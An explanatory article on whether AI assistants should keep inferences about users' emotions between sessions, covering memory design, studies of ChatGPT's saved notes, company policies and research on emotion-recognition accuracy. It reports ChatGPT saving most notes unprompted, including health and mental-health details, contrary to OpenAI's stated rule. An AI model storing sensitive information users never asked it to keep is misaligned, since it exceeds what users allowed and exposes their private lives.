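# Should AI assistants be allowed to store inferences about users' emotional states across sessions?

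## What does it mean for an AI assistant to store an inference about someone's feelings?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that produces a reply from the text it receives. On its own, the model keeps nothing between conversations, so the companies that make these assistants have added memory, a feature that saves information about a user and feeds it into later conversations. Much of that information is mundane, such as a job title or a nut allergy, but some of it concerns how the user feels.

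An *emotion inference* is a conclusion that software draws about what a person feels, as opposed to a feeling the person has stated. It becomes a *stored emotional inference* when the assistant keeps it where later sessions can use it. A user's *emotional profile* consists of all the stored inferences and stated feelings about them. Whether assistants should be allowed to keep such profiles, and on what terms, depends a good deal on what they keep and where.

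### From a message to a changed reply

Petra works in claims at an insurance firm. On Tuesday 3 March, shortly after eleven at night, she types "I can't face work again" into her assistant. She types the same sentence on Monday 9 March and Thursday 12 March, each time in a new chat.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Leaving out the parts that matter only for software with goals of its own, the loop comes down to two lines:

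reply = π(x, R(M, x))

new M = U(M, x, reply)

Here x is the user's message and M is the memory store. R retrieves material from the store, π is the language model that responds, and U writes to the store and tidies it.

On the first Tuesday, M contains nothing about Petra's mood. The model replies to her sentence with something like "That sounds exhausting. Has anything happened?" This reply relies on an inference about her feelings, because Petra hasn't named any. She may be full of dread, bored, coming down with flu, or repeating a joke she makes every week. If the assistant writes nothing down, the inference isn't stored and disappears when the session ends.

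In ChatGPT, the model stores notes about the user in a separate step, by calling a tool labelled "bio" that can add, change or delete them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced each note to the message that triggered the call, using chat records that 80 people had requested under European data protection law and then donated. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that over 95% of ChatGPT memory updates were made without a user's command. OpenAI's policy, as Dash and colleagues summarise it, rules out storing short-lived facts, and also rules out storing sensitive data such as health information unless the user asks. Petra's sentence could count as a passing complaint, a health matter or useful context, and under this policy only the last should produce a note. Suppose that after the third evening the model writes the note "User is anxious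 about work."

The note goes into a database. The language model itself does not change. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, compare the process to rereading notes, and *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives the formal version: memory affects the output only through the text that the system retrieves. That is convenient for anyone who wants to regulate it, since a company can find, list and erase database records far more easily than it can remove something from a trained model. (The separation is not watertight. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, if the user has left that setting on.)

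Two weeks later, Petra opens a new chat and asks for help with an email accepting a job as team leader. The software now retrieves its stored notes about her. In the simplest design, it places all the notes before her question and passes both to the model. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as common among deployed assistants. Other designs search for notes that look relevant. Either way, the model's input now includes "User is anxious about work", though Petra didn't mention anxiety in her request.

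Without the note, the assistant just drafts the email, but with it, the assistant may add that she could ask for a trial period first, given how stressful work has been. That might be thoughtful, or it might talk her out of a promotion she wants. A note can also affect replies on subjects it has nothing to do with. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models questions from one area of life alongside irrelevant notes from other areas. The median failure rate was 53%, where a failure was a reply that the notes had inappropriately influenced. They had searched for cases likely to provoke such failures, so this figure is weak evidence of how often they happen in everyday use.

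If Petra then answers "maybe I'm not ready for it", the write step can use that sentence, which the assistant's own suggestion helped to produce. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

### Stated or inferred, passing or lasting

Notes about feelings can differ in their source and in how long they are supposed to hold true. People and software often treat these two differences as one.

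| | A passing state | A lasting trait |
|---|---|---|
| Petra stated it | "Said on 3 March that she was dreading work" | "Says she has always been a worrier" |
| Software inferred it | "Was upset on Tuesday" | "Is an anxious person" |

All four can be stored as short, similar sentences. Unless a note includes its date and origin, a model that receives it later can rely only on the wording. Dash and colleagues reproduce a real ChatGPT note recording that the user "has been feeling lonely at times". Nobody can tell from those words alone whether the user typed "I'm lonely" or asked where to meet people in a new city.

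The line between stated and inferred is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Dash and colleagues grade notes on a five-point scale: directly stated, paraphrased or summarised, logically inferred, weakly supported, and unsupported or contradicted. They graded a note that a user likes Nirvana as weakly supported, because the user had only asked for similar bands. On the same scale, "Petra said she could not face work" is directly stated, "Petra dreads going to work" is a fair inference, and "Petra has burnout" is weakly supported at best. A rule that treats stated feelings more leniently than inferred ones therefore needs a cut-off on this scale, and the first disputes will be about paraphrased notes.

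As for duration, psychologists distinguish a *state*, which is how someone is at the moment, from a *trait*, which is how someone generally is. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, illustrate it with a student, John, who writes one panicky email to a professor and one confident one. His personality is the same in both. They model what a piece of text reveals about a person as a sum:

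observed profile = trait + state + measurement error

One study scored 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user from different forums, on 26 psychological scales. Stable differences between people accounted for about 26% of the total variance, and the remaining 74% was variation within the same person across contexts.

That 74% is better read as an upper limit, because the method cannot separate state from measurement error and counts both toward the figure. The researchers argue that error is not the main explanation, since two different extraction methods gave nearly the same split. The scales also cover personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, and a language model filled them in, so the figure does not measure moods directly. But if the true figure is close to that, a few messages from one setting are a poor guide to character, and Petra wrote all three of hers late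 at night, at home, about work.

### How "was upset on Tuesday" becomes "is an anxious person"

No one has to program an assistant to make this leap. It follows from an ordinary piece of housekeeping called consolidation, in which the software replaces several dated records with one general record. Du gives a harmless example: a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system concludes that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. Anyone would want that. The same operation on Petra's chats might run like this:

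1. "On 3 March the user said she couldn't face work."
2. "User often feels anxious about work."
3. "User is an anxious person."

Each version is shorter than the last and looks more reusable. The dates disappear first, then the subject of the worry. All three evenings may have fallen within two weeks when her department was preparing for an audit, but version 3 would leave that out. Du uses the term "summarization drift" for the general problem that every round of compression silently discards rare details. He adds that systems usually turn episodes into general knowledge through developers' rules or periodic summaries by a language model, both of which are hard to validate.

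Some designers have tried to handle emotional records more carefully. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026) describes a filter that decides whether a short-term emotional state should enter long-term memory, so that transient observations don't flood it. Such a filter could well discard a single bad Tuesday, but three bad evenings are a harder case because the system would look for recurrence. *Significant Other AI* (2025) proposes storing links between situations and emotional responses, such as "presentations → anxiety". This keeps the circumstance attached to the feeling. "Audits → anxiety" would be a much less damaging note about Petra than version 3, though it would still be a lasting inference.

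If she moves to a job she likes in May, the note should change. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on long simulated dialogues and scored, among other things, whether each system correctly judged that an emotional memory needed updating. The best one scored 26%. It also left about 97% of unchanged facts alone, which suggests that its usual mistake was to leave an old feeling in place. A language model given the entire conversation, without a memory system, had a combined score for updating of 69%, against 38% for the best memory system, so much of the loss seems to occur in the note-keeping. Another language model did the marking, and the five systems did not include ChatGPT's or Claude's own memory.

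### Words, voices and hours

So far, the evidence of Petra's feelings has been her words. Software can also infer feelings from her voice or face, or from her pattern of use over weeks.

Speech carries pitch, pace and hesitation, which a transcript loses. AI Singapore's *Updates to Gemini 2.5 from Google DeepMind* (2025) describes a feature Google offers developers that lets its Gemini models detect emotion in the user's voice and respond to it. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* lists this feature among the live audio options as "affective dialog". An assistant can detect a shaky voice during a call without keeping a record of it, so detection and storage should be considered separately, as with text. The EU's AI Act treats speech and text differently, because it uses the term *emotion recognition system* only for software that works from biometric data, meaning data from technical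 processing of a person's body or behaviour, such as face, voice or typing rhythm.

An assistant can infer feelings from patterns over time even if no message has emotional content. Suppose Petra never types her sentence, but starts asking her usual questions about spreadsheets and recipes at one in the morning, along with more questions about sleep. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, a doctor's essay, Blashki (2026) imagines an assistant remarking that a user's questions have shifted over three months towards stress, sleep and coping, and asking whether the user is all right, though the user has disclosed nothing. Companies already draw other conclusions from such patterns. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists general topics and the times of day a person uses the product among the signals for guessing whether an account belongs to someone under 18.

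The time of day when someone talks to an assistant carries a little information about their mood. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat histories of 766 people with their answers to a standard depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7% for the rest, and more of them returned to mental-health topics month after month. The paper notes that shift work, caregiving or insomnia could also explain late hours, and a gap of four or five percentage points between groups does not identify any individual. It emphasizes that a user like this may look ordinary in any single exchange, while the pattern is visible across the history. An assistant can find such a pattern only if the history has been stored.

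### Three places where a feeling can sit

Assistants keep past conversations in more than one form, and the difference decides what a user achieves by pressing "delete".

A *saved memory* is a single written note, such as "User is anxious about work", stored separately from the chat it came from. A *memory summary* is an overview that the software continually rewrites using past chats and other sources. In ChatGPT, those sources can include files and a connected Gmail account, and OpenAI says the summary may not show everything that memory can draw on. *Searchable chat history* is the conversations themselves, which the assistant can search when a question seems to call for it.

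Petra now finds the note and deletes it, but her three chats remain, with their dates and times. The assistant can draw the same conclusion from the same three sentences the next time it rewrites its summary. Turning memory off may not prevent this either. OpenAI warns that if a user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may have created new memories from chats still in the history. To remove something for good, the company tells users to delete the saved memory, the original chat, and any other source where the information appears. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries that Claude generated from it.

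Developers can control some of this. When a Claude user permits memory of sensitive topics, Anthropic applies the permission only from then on. But whatever the settings for saved notes, a model that searches old chats can still make the same inference while writing a reply and then discard it. That isn't a stored emotional inference under the definition above, although Petra gets the same advice about her promotion either way.

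### Four possible rules

Lawmakers and companies have four broad options, and parts of each already exist in products.

Under a ban, an assistant could not keep any inference about a user's emotions after a session ends. Petra would get a sympathetic answer on Tuesday, but the following Monday the assistant would have no record of how she had seemed to feel. Claude has similar bans for other data. Anthropic says Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status to memory, even when the user asks. Anyone writing a ban on emotional inferences would have to decide whether it also covers feelings that Petra states and wants remembered.

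Opt-in means that the assistant stores nothing of this kind until the user has actively agreed. Anthropic takes this approach to what it calls sensitive topics, which cover health, religion, politics and "other similar areas". "Petra has depression" clearly belongs in this category. "Petra dreads Mondays" could count as either sensitive or everyday, and the difference matters because Claude's memory for everyday topics is on by default for individual accounts.

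That default is an example of the third option, storage with an opt-out, in which the assistant keeps what it infers unless the user finds the setting and turns it off. The assistant would keep a note about Petra's anxiety though she had never considered whether she wanted one.

A separate safety exception can accompany any of the other three, letting an assistant retain signs of serious danger, such as talk of suicide, even where the ordinary rule forbids storage or the user has declined it. OpenAI already has such an exception. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not disable limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, and the company keeps its *safety summaries*, short-lived notes about earlier signs of serious risk, separate from ordinary memory. The difficulty is deciding how strong a sign must be to qualify. "I can't face work again", said three times in ten days, is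 a weak sign of danger. "I can't face any of this again" is a stronger one, but it may not be enough either.

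## How much do assistants already store about how their users feel?

Petra is invented, but real accounts contain notes like hers, and researchers began counting them in 2026. The counts are rough because most cover only ChatGPT and all rely on a language model to judge what another has written.

### Two thousand notes from 65 people

Dash and colleagues made the most careful count of saved memories. They recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Of the 80 people whose records they analysed, 65 had at least one saved memory, and those 65 had 2,050 in total, or about 32 each. Most participants lived in Europe or the United States and nearly three-quarters were men, so the results may not apply to other users.

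The researchers searched the message behind each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without one. The search may have missed some requests, because the trigger words they list are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in another language. But it would have to have missed a great many for users to have requested most of the notes.

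The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each note for seven kinds of mental state: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and the understanding of non-literal language. GPT-4o then checked its labels and removed any that the note didn't support. Two of the researchers labelled a smaller sample by hand. Their labels matched each other in 96% of cases and the model's in 93%, so the model's labels are probably good enough for a rough count.

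By this method, 52% of the notes had some psychological content. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention and 14% an emotion, and a single note could fall into several groups. Notes with an emotion in them therefore make up about 7% of the total:

0.52 × 0.14 ≈ 0.07

That is roughly 150 notes, or an average of a little over two per person, though they probably weren't evenly spread. One note the researchers reproduce, with the name removed, reads "UserName has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions." Their example of an emotional note is the one about feeling lonely at times "despite having friends and family".

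### Goals and feelings

Dash and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's psychological notes concern what people want. They conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting goals over passing feelings, in line with OpenAI's stated preference for durable information. But the notes may follow this pattern only because people type "I want" far more often than "I feel". Showing a preference would require comparing the share of emotions in the notes with the share in the conversations, which the paper does not do.

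The researchers also define desires broadly, to include preferences as well as wishes and goals, so a note that someone likes short answers could count as psychological. The 52% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since only about 14% of all the notes had psychological content without any desire.

Even a small share of emotional notes can be a concern, because these notes can describe lasting traits. The researchers class emotions as momentary, unlike goals and beliefs, but the note "has a fear of failure" is undated and describes a trait. A user with only two emotional notes may therefore have two lasting descriptions of their character on file.

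GPT-4o also graded how well each note was supported by everything the user had written, using the five-point scale from the previous section. It rated 77% of notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Some of the low grades were undeserved, because ChatGPT had drawn on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. If the 9% in the two lowest grades applied to the emotional notes, 13 or 14 of them would lack proper support. The real number could well be higher, because the 9% covers notes of every kind and feelings are harder to get right than facts such as job titles.

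The five-point grades are better evidence of accuracy than the paper's headline figure, which is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. The researchers got that figure by checking how many of a note's words occurred somewhere in the user's history, so "User is an anxious person" could score well if Petra had once described her sister as anxious.

### A larger count

*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a 2026 blog post by Garimella, analysed 12,112 memory notes from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. The users had donated their complete ChatGPT exports, and GPT-5 labelled the notes. About 65% recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, such as learning intermediate Mandarin, and Garimella concludes that memory is mostly mundane.

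This is compatible with the 52% above. Garimella classifies a note that a user wants concise replies as mundane, but Dash and colleagues may classify it as a desire.

Garimella calls 84 of the 12,112 notes, or 0.7%, highly sensitive. This group covers mental-health crises, addiction, trauma and domestic violence, along with matters such as immigration status and money trouble. The 84 notes belonged to 46 people, or 6% of the users. For anyone deciding whether to regulate, the share of people matters more than the share of notes, because harmless notes about a user don't make a sensitive one less worrying. One note recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder.

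Someone who reads all of a user's notes together can learn things that no single note states. Garimella had GPT-5 read the full list of notes for each of the 577 users who had at least three. It classified 46 of them, or 8%, as using ChatGPT as a substitute for therapy.

The weakness of this count is that GPT-5 did all the labelling. Garimella spot-checked some of the notes but reports no systematic comparison with human labels, describes the work as a first pass that took a few hours and cost less than $10, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. GPT-5 also labelled whether each note contained a psychological inference, but the post gives no rate for this, so there is no second estimate to compare with the 7%. Only 0.6% of the notes were labelled as showing any sign of a user's request, well below the 4% in the smaller study. If GPT-5 judged this from the notes alone, it would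 have missed many requests, since "User is vegetarian" reads the same whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to remember it.

### After the notes

Both counts concern notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. OpenAI began to replace that system in June 2026. Its *Dreaming* describes the replacement, the background process behind the memory summary. An early version of this process had supplemented the saved notes since April 2025. The new version became the basis of memory for paying users in the United States first, and free accounts were to follow over the next few weeks.

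The new system could store more about users' feelings, but it could also keep that information more up to date. OpenAI explains that the old system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, whereas the new one can more easily pick up what users mention naturally in conversation. Petra's late-night complaints are that sort of material. But the new system also revises old information over time. In the company's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If it did the same for emotions, "anxious about work" might become "was anxious during the March audit", which would be a great improvement. The company describes tests of whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and keeps up to date, but no test of whether it leaves out things it shouldn't keep.

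Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-writing, then ran them on about 13,600 messages, most of which had not led to a note. The share of notes with psychological content rose modestly, from 52% to between 55% and 59%. This suggests that a system that wrote notes as freely as these models did would produce many more of them, with a similar share containing psychological content.

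In June and July 2026, while OpenAI was making the change, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI companion app Replika. The tests used free accounts, so some of the ChatGPT results may still reflect the older system. The researchers invented two users with 83 personal details each, ranging from diet to medical history, self-harm and psychological traits such as emotional stability.

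In the version of the test closest to ordinary use, each invented user held about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns. The user mentioned the details while asking for help with emails, plans and personal problems, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the separate memory. They looked at the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each detail individually. A detail counted as stored if it turned up in any of these three checks.

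ChatGPT kept 67 of the 83 details (81%), including 91% of the health details and every detail about sensitive events, a category that covers difficult periods with mental health. Claude kept the fewest, at 31%.

These figures are much too high to use as estimates for ordinary accounts. The invented users disclosed a lifetime of trouble in about a dozen chats, and the researchers chose unusual details so that assistants couldn't answer correctly by guessing. Jarin and colleagues also tested only whether assistants retain what users state, and did not examine what assistants infer. The test does show that ChatGPT could retain most of a user's painful disclosures without being asked.

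It also suggests that counting notes may miss much of what an assistant remembers. ChatGPT's memory page displayed about 40% of the 83 details, but ChatGPT recalled about 71% when asked directly. For Claude, both methods found the same share.

### What the companies say they store

The table shows the companies' positions in late 2026 alongside the results of that test. The information on Copilot, Replika and Meta AI comes from Jarin and colleagues.

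| Assistant | Is memory on by default? | Position on health details | Share of the 83 details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | OpenAI's pages differ (see below) | 81% |
| Claude | Yes, on individual plans | Stores them only if the user opts in | 31% |
| Gemini | Yes, but Google relies on consent in the EU and UK | Aims to avoid unprompted assumptions about them | 34% |
| Copilot | Yes | Jarin and colleagues describe none | 40% |
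| Replika | Yes | Leaves it to users not to share personal information | About 59% (implied by the average for all five) |
| Meta AI | Meta dropped long-term memory during 2026 | Not applicable | Not tested |

OpenAI's position has become less clear over time. The rule against saving health details unless users ask goes back to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a promise that Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) dates to February 2024. OpenAI's help page *Your year with ChatGPT* repeats the rule in the present tense. But on its main memory page, OpenAI now warns only that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it", and advises anyone who doesn't want this to use a temporary chat.

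ChatGPT's behavior is closer to the warning than to the promise. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o look for *special category data*, the personal data that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects most strictly. It found such data in 7% of notes, most often about health, and 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories. These labels are less reliable than the psychological ones, because GPT-4o agreed with the human labels only 74% of the time. The test with invented users is stronger evidence against the promise, because the researchers know that nobody asked ChatGPT to remember those health details.

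Some users are glad that ChatGPT remembers such things. Axios describes a woman who asked it which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

Anthropic has the clearest rule, its opt-in for sensitive topics, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* also promises a notice each time Claude saves something of this kind. Claude's behaviour was broadly consistent with this. In a separate run, Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that contained words such as "remember". Claude acknowledged saving the health details in 3% of cases, against 80% for ChatGPT. (The tests may have taken place before Anthropic introduced the current setting.)

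The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* relays an objection to the notices from the technology writer David Gewirtz, who says a warning every time the subject comes up may not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help. Many of the people who would find an emotional memory most useful are in that position.

Google's position is less clear. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced that Gemini would draw on earlier conversations by default in Canada, and Google's *Make the switch* later renamed the feature "memory". In the EU and UK, Google relies on users' consent for this feature, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The notice also lists "personalised insights" among the data that Gemini generates and Google collects. That phrase could cover a conclusion about someone's mood, although Google doesn't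 say that it does.

*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a feature that links the Gemini app to a user's email and photos. Woodward, who runs the app, writes that Gemini aims to avoid "making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health". This commitment concerns what Gemini assumes when it answers and does not limit what it stores. Woodward also shows how an inference about feelings can fail. Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course and conclude that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son.

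Replika makes its users responsible for withholding personal information, which is difficult to do in an app designed for emotional companionship.

None of these rules mentions emotions. OpenAI and Google give health as their example of sensitive information, and it's unclear whether Anthropic's longer list covers a note like "Petra dreads Mondays." In the tests, Claude kept the fewest details of the five assistants, but it kept all the financial ones, such as income and net worth. Anthropic's exclusions include financial account numbers but not income. If Claude treats feelings the same way, it may save the note about Mondays by default.

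## How accurately can software tell what someone feels?

If an assistant stores "User is anxious about work" and Petra isn't anxious, every later reply that uses the note starts from a mistake. Whether to allow such notes depends partly on how often they would be right. Psychologists have argued for decades about how reliably emotions can be inferred, mostly from faces. Petra's assistant can't see her face when she types, but the difficulties researchers found with faces also arise with words and voices.

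### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It concluded that the evidence doesn't support what it calls the common view, that an observer can infer feelings from facial expressions, such as anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. The problems it identified were limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, and a recital in the EU's AI Act later repeated all three.

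*Reliability* is how often people who have an emotion make the expected face. Barrett and colleagues cite a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Software that relied on scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most of it.

*Specificity* is whether people make a given face only when they have the emotion linked to it. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Measuring how often requires counting the scowls of people who aren't angry, which few studies do. The review sorts research on facial movements into seven groups, and rates specificity as unknown in five and unsupported in two. Across two studies of winning judo fighters, contact with an audience predicted Duchenne smiles better than the winners' own ratings of how happy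 they felt. Many psychologists have taken these smiles, which raise the cheeks and crinkle the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In the smaller study, only 8 of 55 winners produced one, and all eight did so while interacting with someone.

*Generalisability* is whether a finding holds for other people in other places. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies of the Hadza, who live in Tanzania. The studies found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Researchers told participants a story about fear and asked them to pick the matching face. Of the 27 participants who had little contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably chose the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks give for fear. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the same face as a threat.

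Software also makes errors in detecting facial movements, before anyone interprets them. Barrett and colleagues reported in 2019 that such programs were about 90% accurate or better on well-lit, posed, front-facing photographs but less than 83% accurate on everyday images, judged against expert human coders. Detection has probably improved since then, but even detecting every scowl would not show which of the scowling people are angry.

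### Is 0.30 a lot?

Basic emotion theory holds that each of a few core emotions has its own typical expression. Its defenders think the critics have misinterpreted their own data.

The disputed numbers come from *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a follow-up to the statistical summary above. On a scale where 1 means that an emotion always came with its predicted face, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial expressions were also counted. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces.

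*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. It argues that the link is strong by the standards of the field, up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology and stronger than about three-quarters of the pooled results in earlier reviews of social and personality research. It adds that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out some kinds of study that would have made the link stronger.

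Both sides can be right, because they use the number for different purposes. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it is a poor basis for judging one person on one occasion, and a stored note about Petra is a judgement about one person. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 lets an observer guess correctly about 60% of the time whether someone's emotion is stronger or weaker than average, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

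Later work has given the defenders stronger evidence. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of facial reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the emotions people reported. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it studied, but this concerns what viewers see in a face, which may differ from what the person feels. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* supports the critics. It examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 emotions, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

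The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barrett and colleagues accept that facial movements carry information, but say its meaning depends heavily on the person and the situation. Their opponents mostly show that the information exists. Neither position gives much support to software that records someone as "sad" based on one frame of video.

### Who decides the right answer?

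To score software, researchers need a set of correct answers, called *ground truth*. This is easy to get for photographs of cats, but no instrument can supply it for feelings. Barrett and colleagues point out that when people are angry, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) can rise, fall or stay the same, and that the patterns of brain activity one study links to an emotion tend not to reappear in the next.

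Researchers usually ask other people to judge what a writer felt. In GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments, readers assigned the labels, which cover 27 emotions. Suppose five readers see "I can't face work again" and four of them choose "fear". Software that also answers "fear" is scored as correct, even if the writer had flu and was merely tired, because the score measures agreement with the readers.

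Voice recordings have the same problem, and often a second one. In many collections, actors perform an emotion on request, so the label records which emotion they were told to perform. Barrett and colleagues found that people's faces match the textbook expressions much better when they pose than when they react spontaneously, and the same may well be true of voices.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) write in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text now matches human accuracy. If the correct answers came from listeners' judgments, this means the software identifies roughly the emotion a listener would. That is useful for making an assistant tactful during a call, but it is weaker support for a lasting note about what the caller felt, because listeners also make mistakes. Even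 Keltner and Cordaro, two psychologists sympathetic to basic emotion theory, deny that any set of vocal cues accompanies every experience of an emotion.

Another way to test the software is to ask people how they feel and compare their answers with its inferences. Some answers will be inaccurate because some people cannot put their feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia, and others say "fine" out of habit. But people have evidence about their own feelings that no reader has, so this comparison at least tests whether the software identifies what they feel.

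### When authors mark the answers

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on social media posts. In it, 123 people in the United States supplied 729 of their own posts and picked the emotions each one expressed from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from a screenshot. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task from the same screenshots.

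In the table below, precision is the share of emotions named by the labeller that the author also named. Recall is the share of emotions named by the author that the labeller also named. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1. All three are averages across the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
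| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models beat the human readers overall, mainly by finding more of the emotions that authors had chosen. But most of the emotions a model named were ones the author hadn't chosen.

This sounds worse than it is, because the list includes similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, and a labeller who confuses those two has hardly misunderstood the writer. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, the people who wrote the posts reported the emotions they thought each post *expressed*, which are easier to identify than what they felt when they wrote it. Readers similar to the writer did about as well as the models or better on grief and sadness, the emotions one might most want an assistant to notice.

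Li and colleagues also found that agreement with authors' own labels was close to perfect when the author had used plain words, such as "happy" in a post about joy or "thank you" in one about gratitude. Agreement fell sharply when the text gave few clues. One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and the bird's name and breed, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. A stronger model would interpret the words better, but it can't recover what the author left out.

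The gap between similar and dissimilar readers was small but statistically significant, which suggests that some of the meaning depends on who is writing. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made them only marginally more accurate. Li and colleagues had too few posts from each group to say which of these traits mattered, and they could not recruit enough Hispanic or non-binary people to include those groups.

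Disability can widen the gap between what people feel and what they show. Barrett and colleagues found at best weak evidence that people blind from birth make the expected facial expressions. Parkinson's disease can make a person's voice quiet and flat and their face still, whatever they feel. Dialect causes similar trouble in text, where one speaker uses "not too bad" to complain and another uses it to give good news. These errors don't average out for an individual, because a person's voice and turns of phrase stay the same.

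### Passing the test

One result seems to point the other way. Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average. The people on whom psychologists first validated the tests, many of them university students, had averaged 56%.

In one of the tests, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The natural answer is relief. In other tests, the test-taker has to decide what someone should do about a feeling, such as when a colleague bursts into tears ten minutes before a meeting.

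The models may have seen some of these questions during training, since several of the tests are available online, but their results evidently also reflect a good general knowledge of how emotions work. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios, and human raters found 88% of them not highly similar to any original. When 467 people took both versions, the new questions were about as hard as the old ones.

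Inferring a live user's feelings is a different problem, because each vignette includes the facts that matter and Petra typed only five words. A test-writer would have described her like this: "Petra's department has an audit next week. Her manager has moved the deadline forward twice. At eleven at night she is still thinking about it." Most people could tell what she feels from that description, but the assistant doesn't know about the audit.

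The scoring also rewards typical answers. In the Alfonso test, the correct option comes from a theory of which situations produce which emotions, and in another test, experts chose the correct option. If a real Alfonso had secretly admired his supervisor, he would be sad, and software that answered "relief" would pass the test but be wrong about him. Software also gets help from the list of options, which it wouldn't have in a real conversation. Barrett and colleagues found that people agree much more about the emotion in a face when they choose from a short list than when they use their own words.

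High scores on these tests are a good reason to expect sensible advice about emotions, but they are little evidence of how often an assistant will be right about what the person typing feels. Checking that requires comparing the assistant's inferences with what the person reports.

### What a stored profile does to the reading

Memory could help by supplying the missing facts. If the assistant knew about the audit, it would be better able to interpret Petra's sentence. But a profile also contains facts that are irrelevant to the question, and these can mislead the model.

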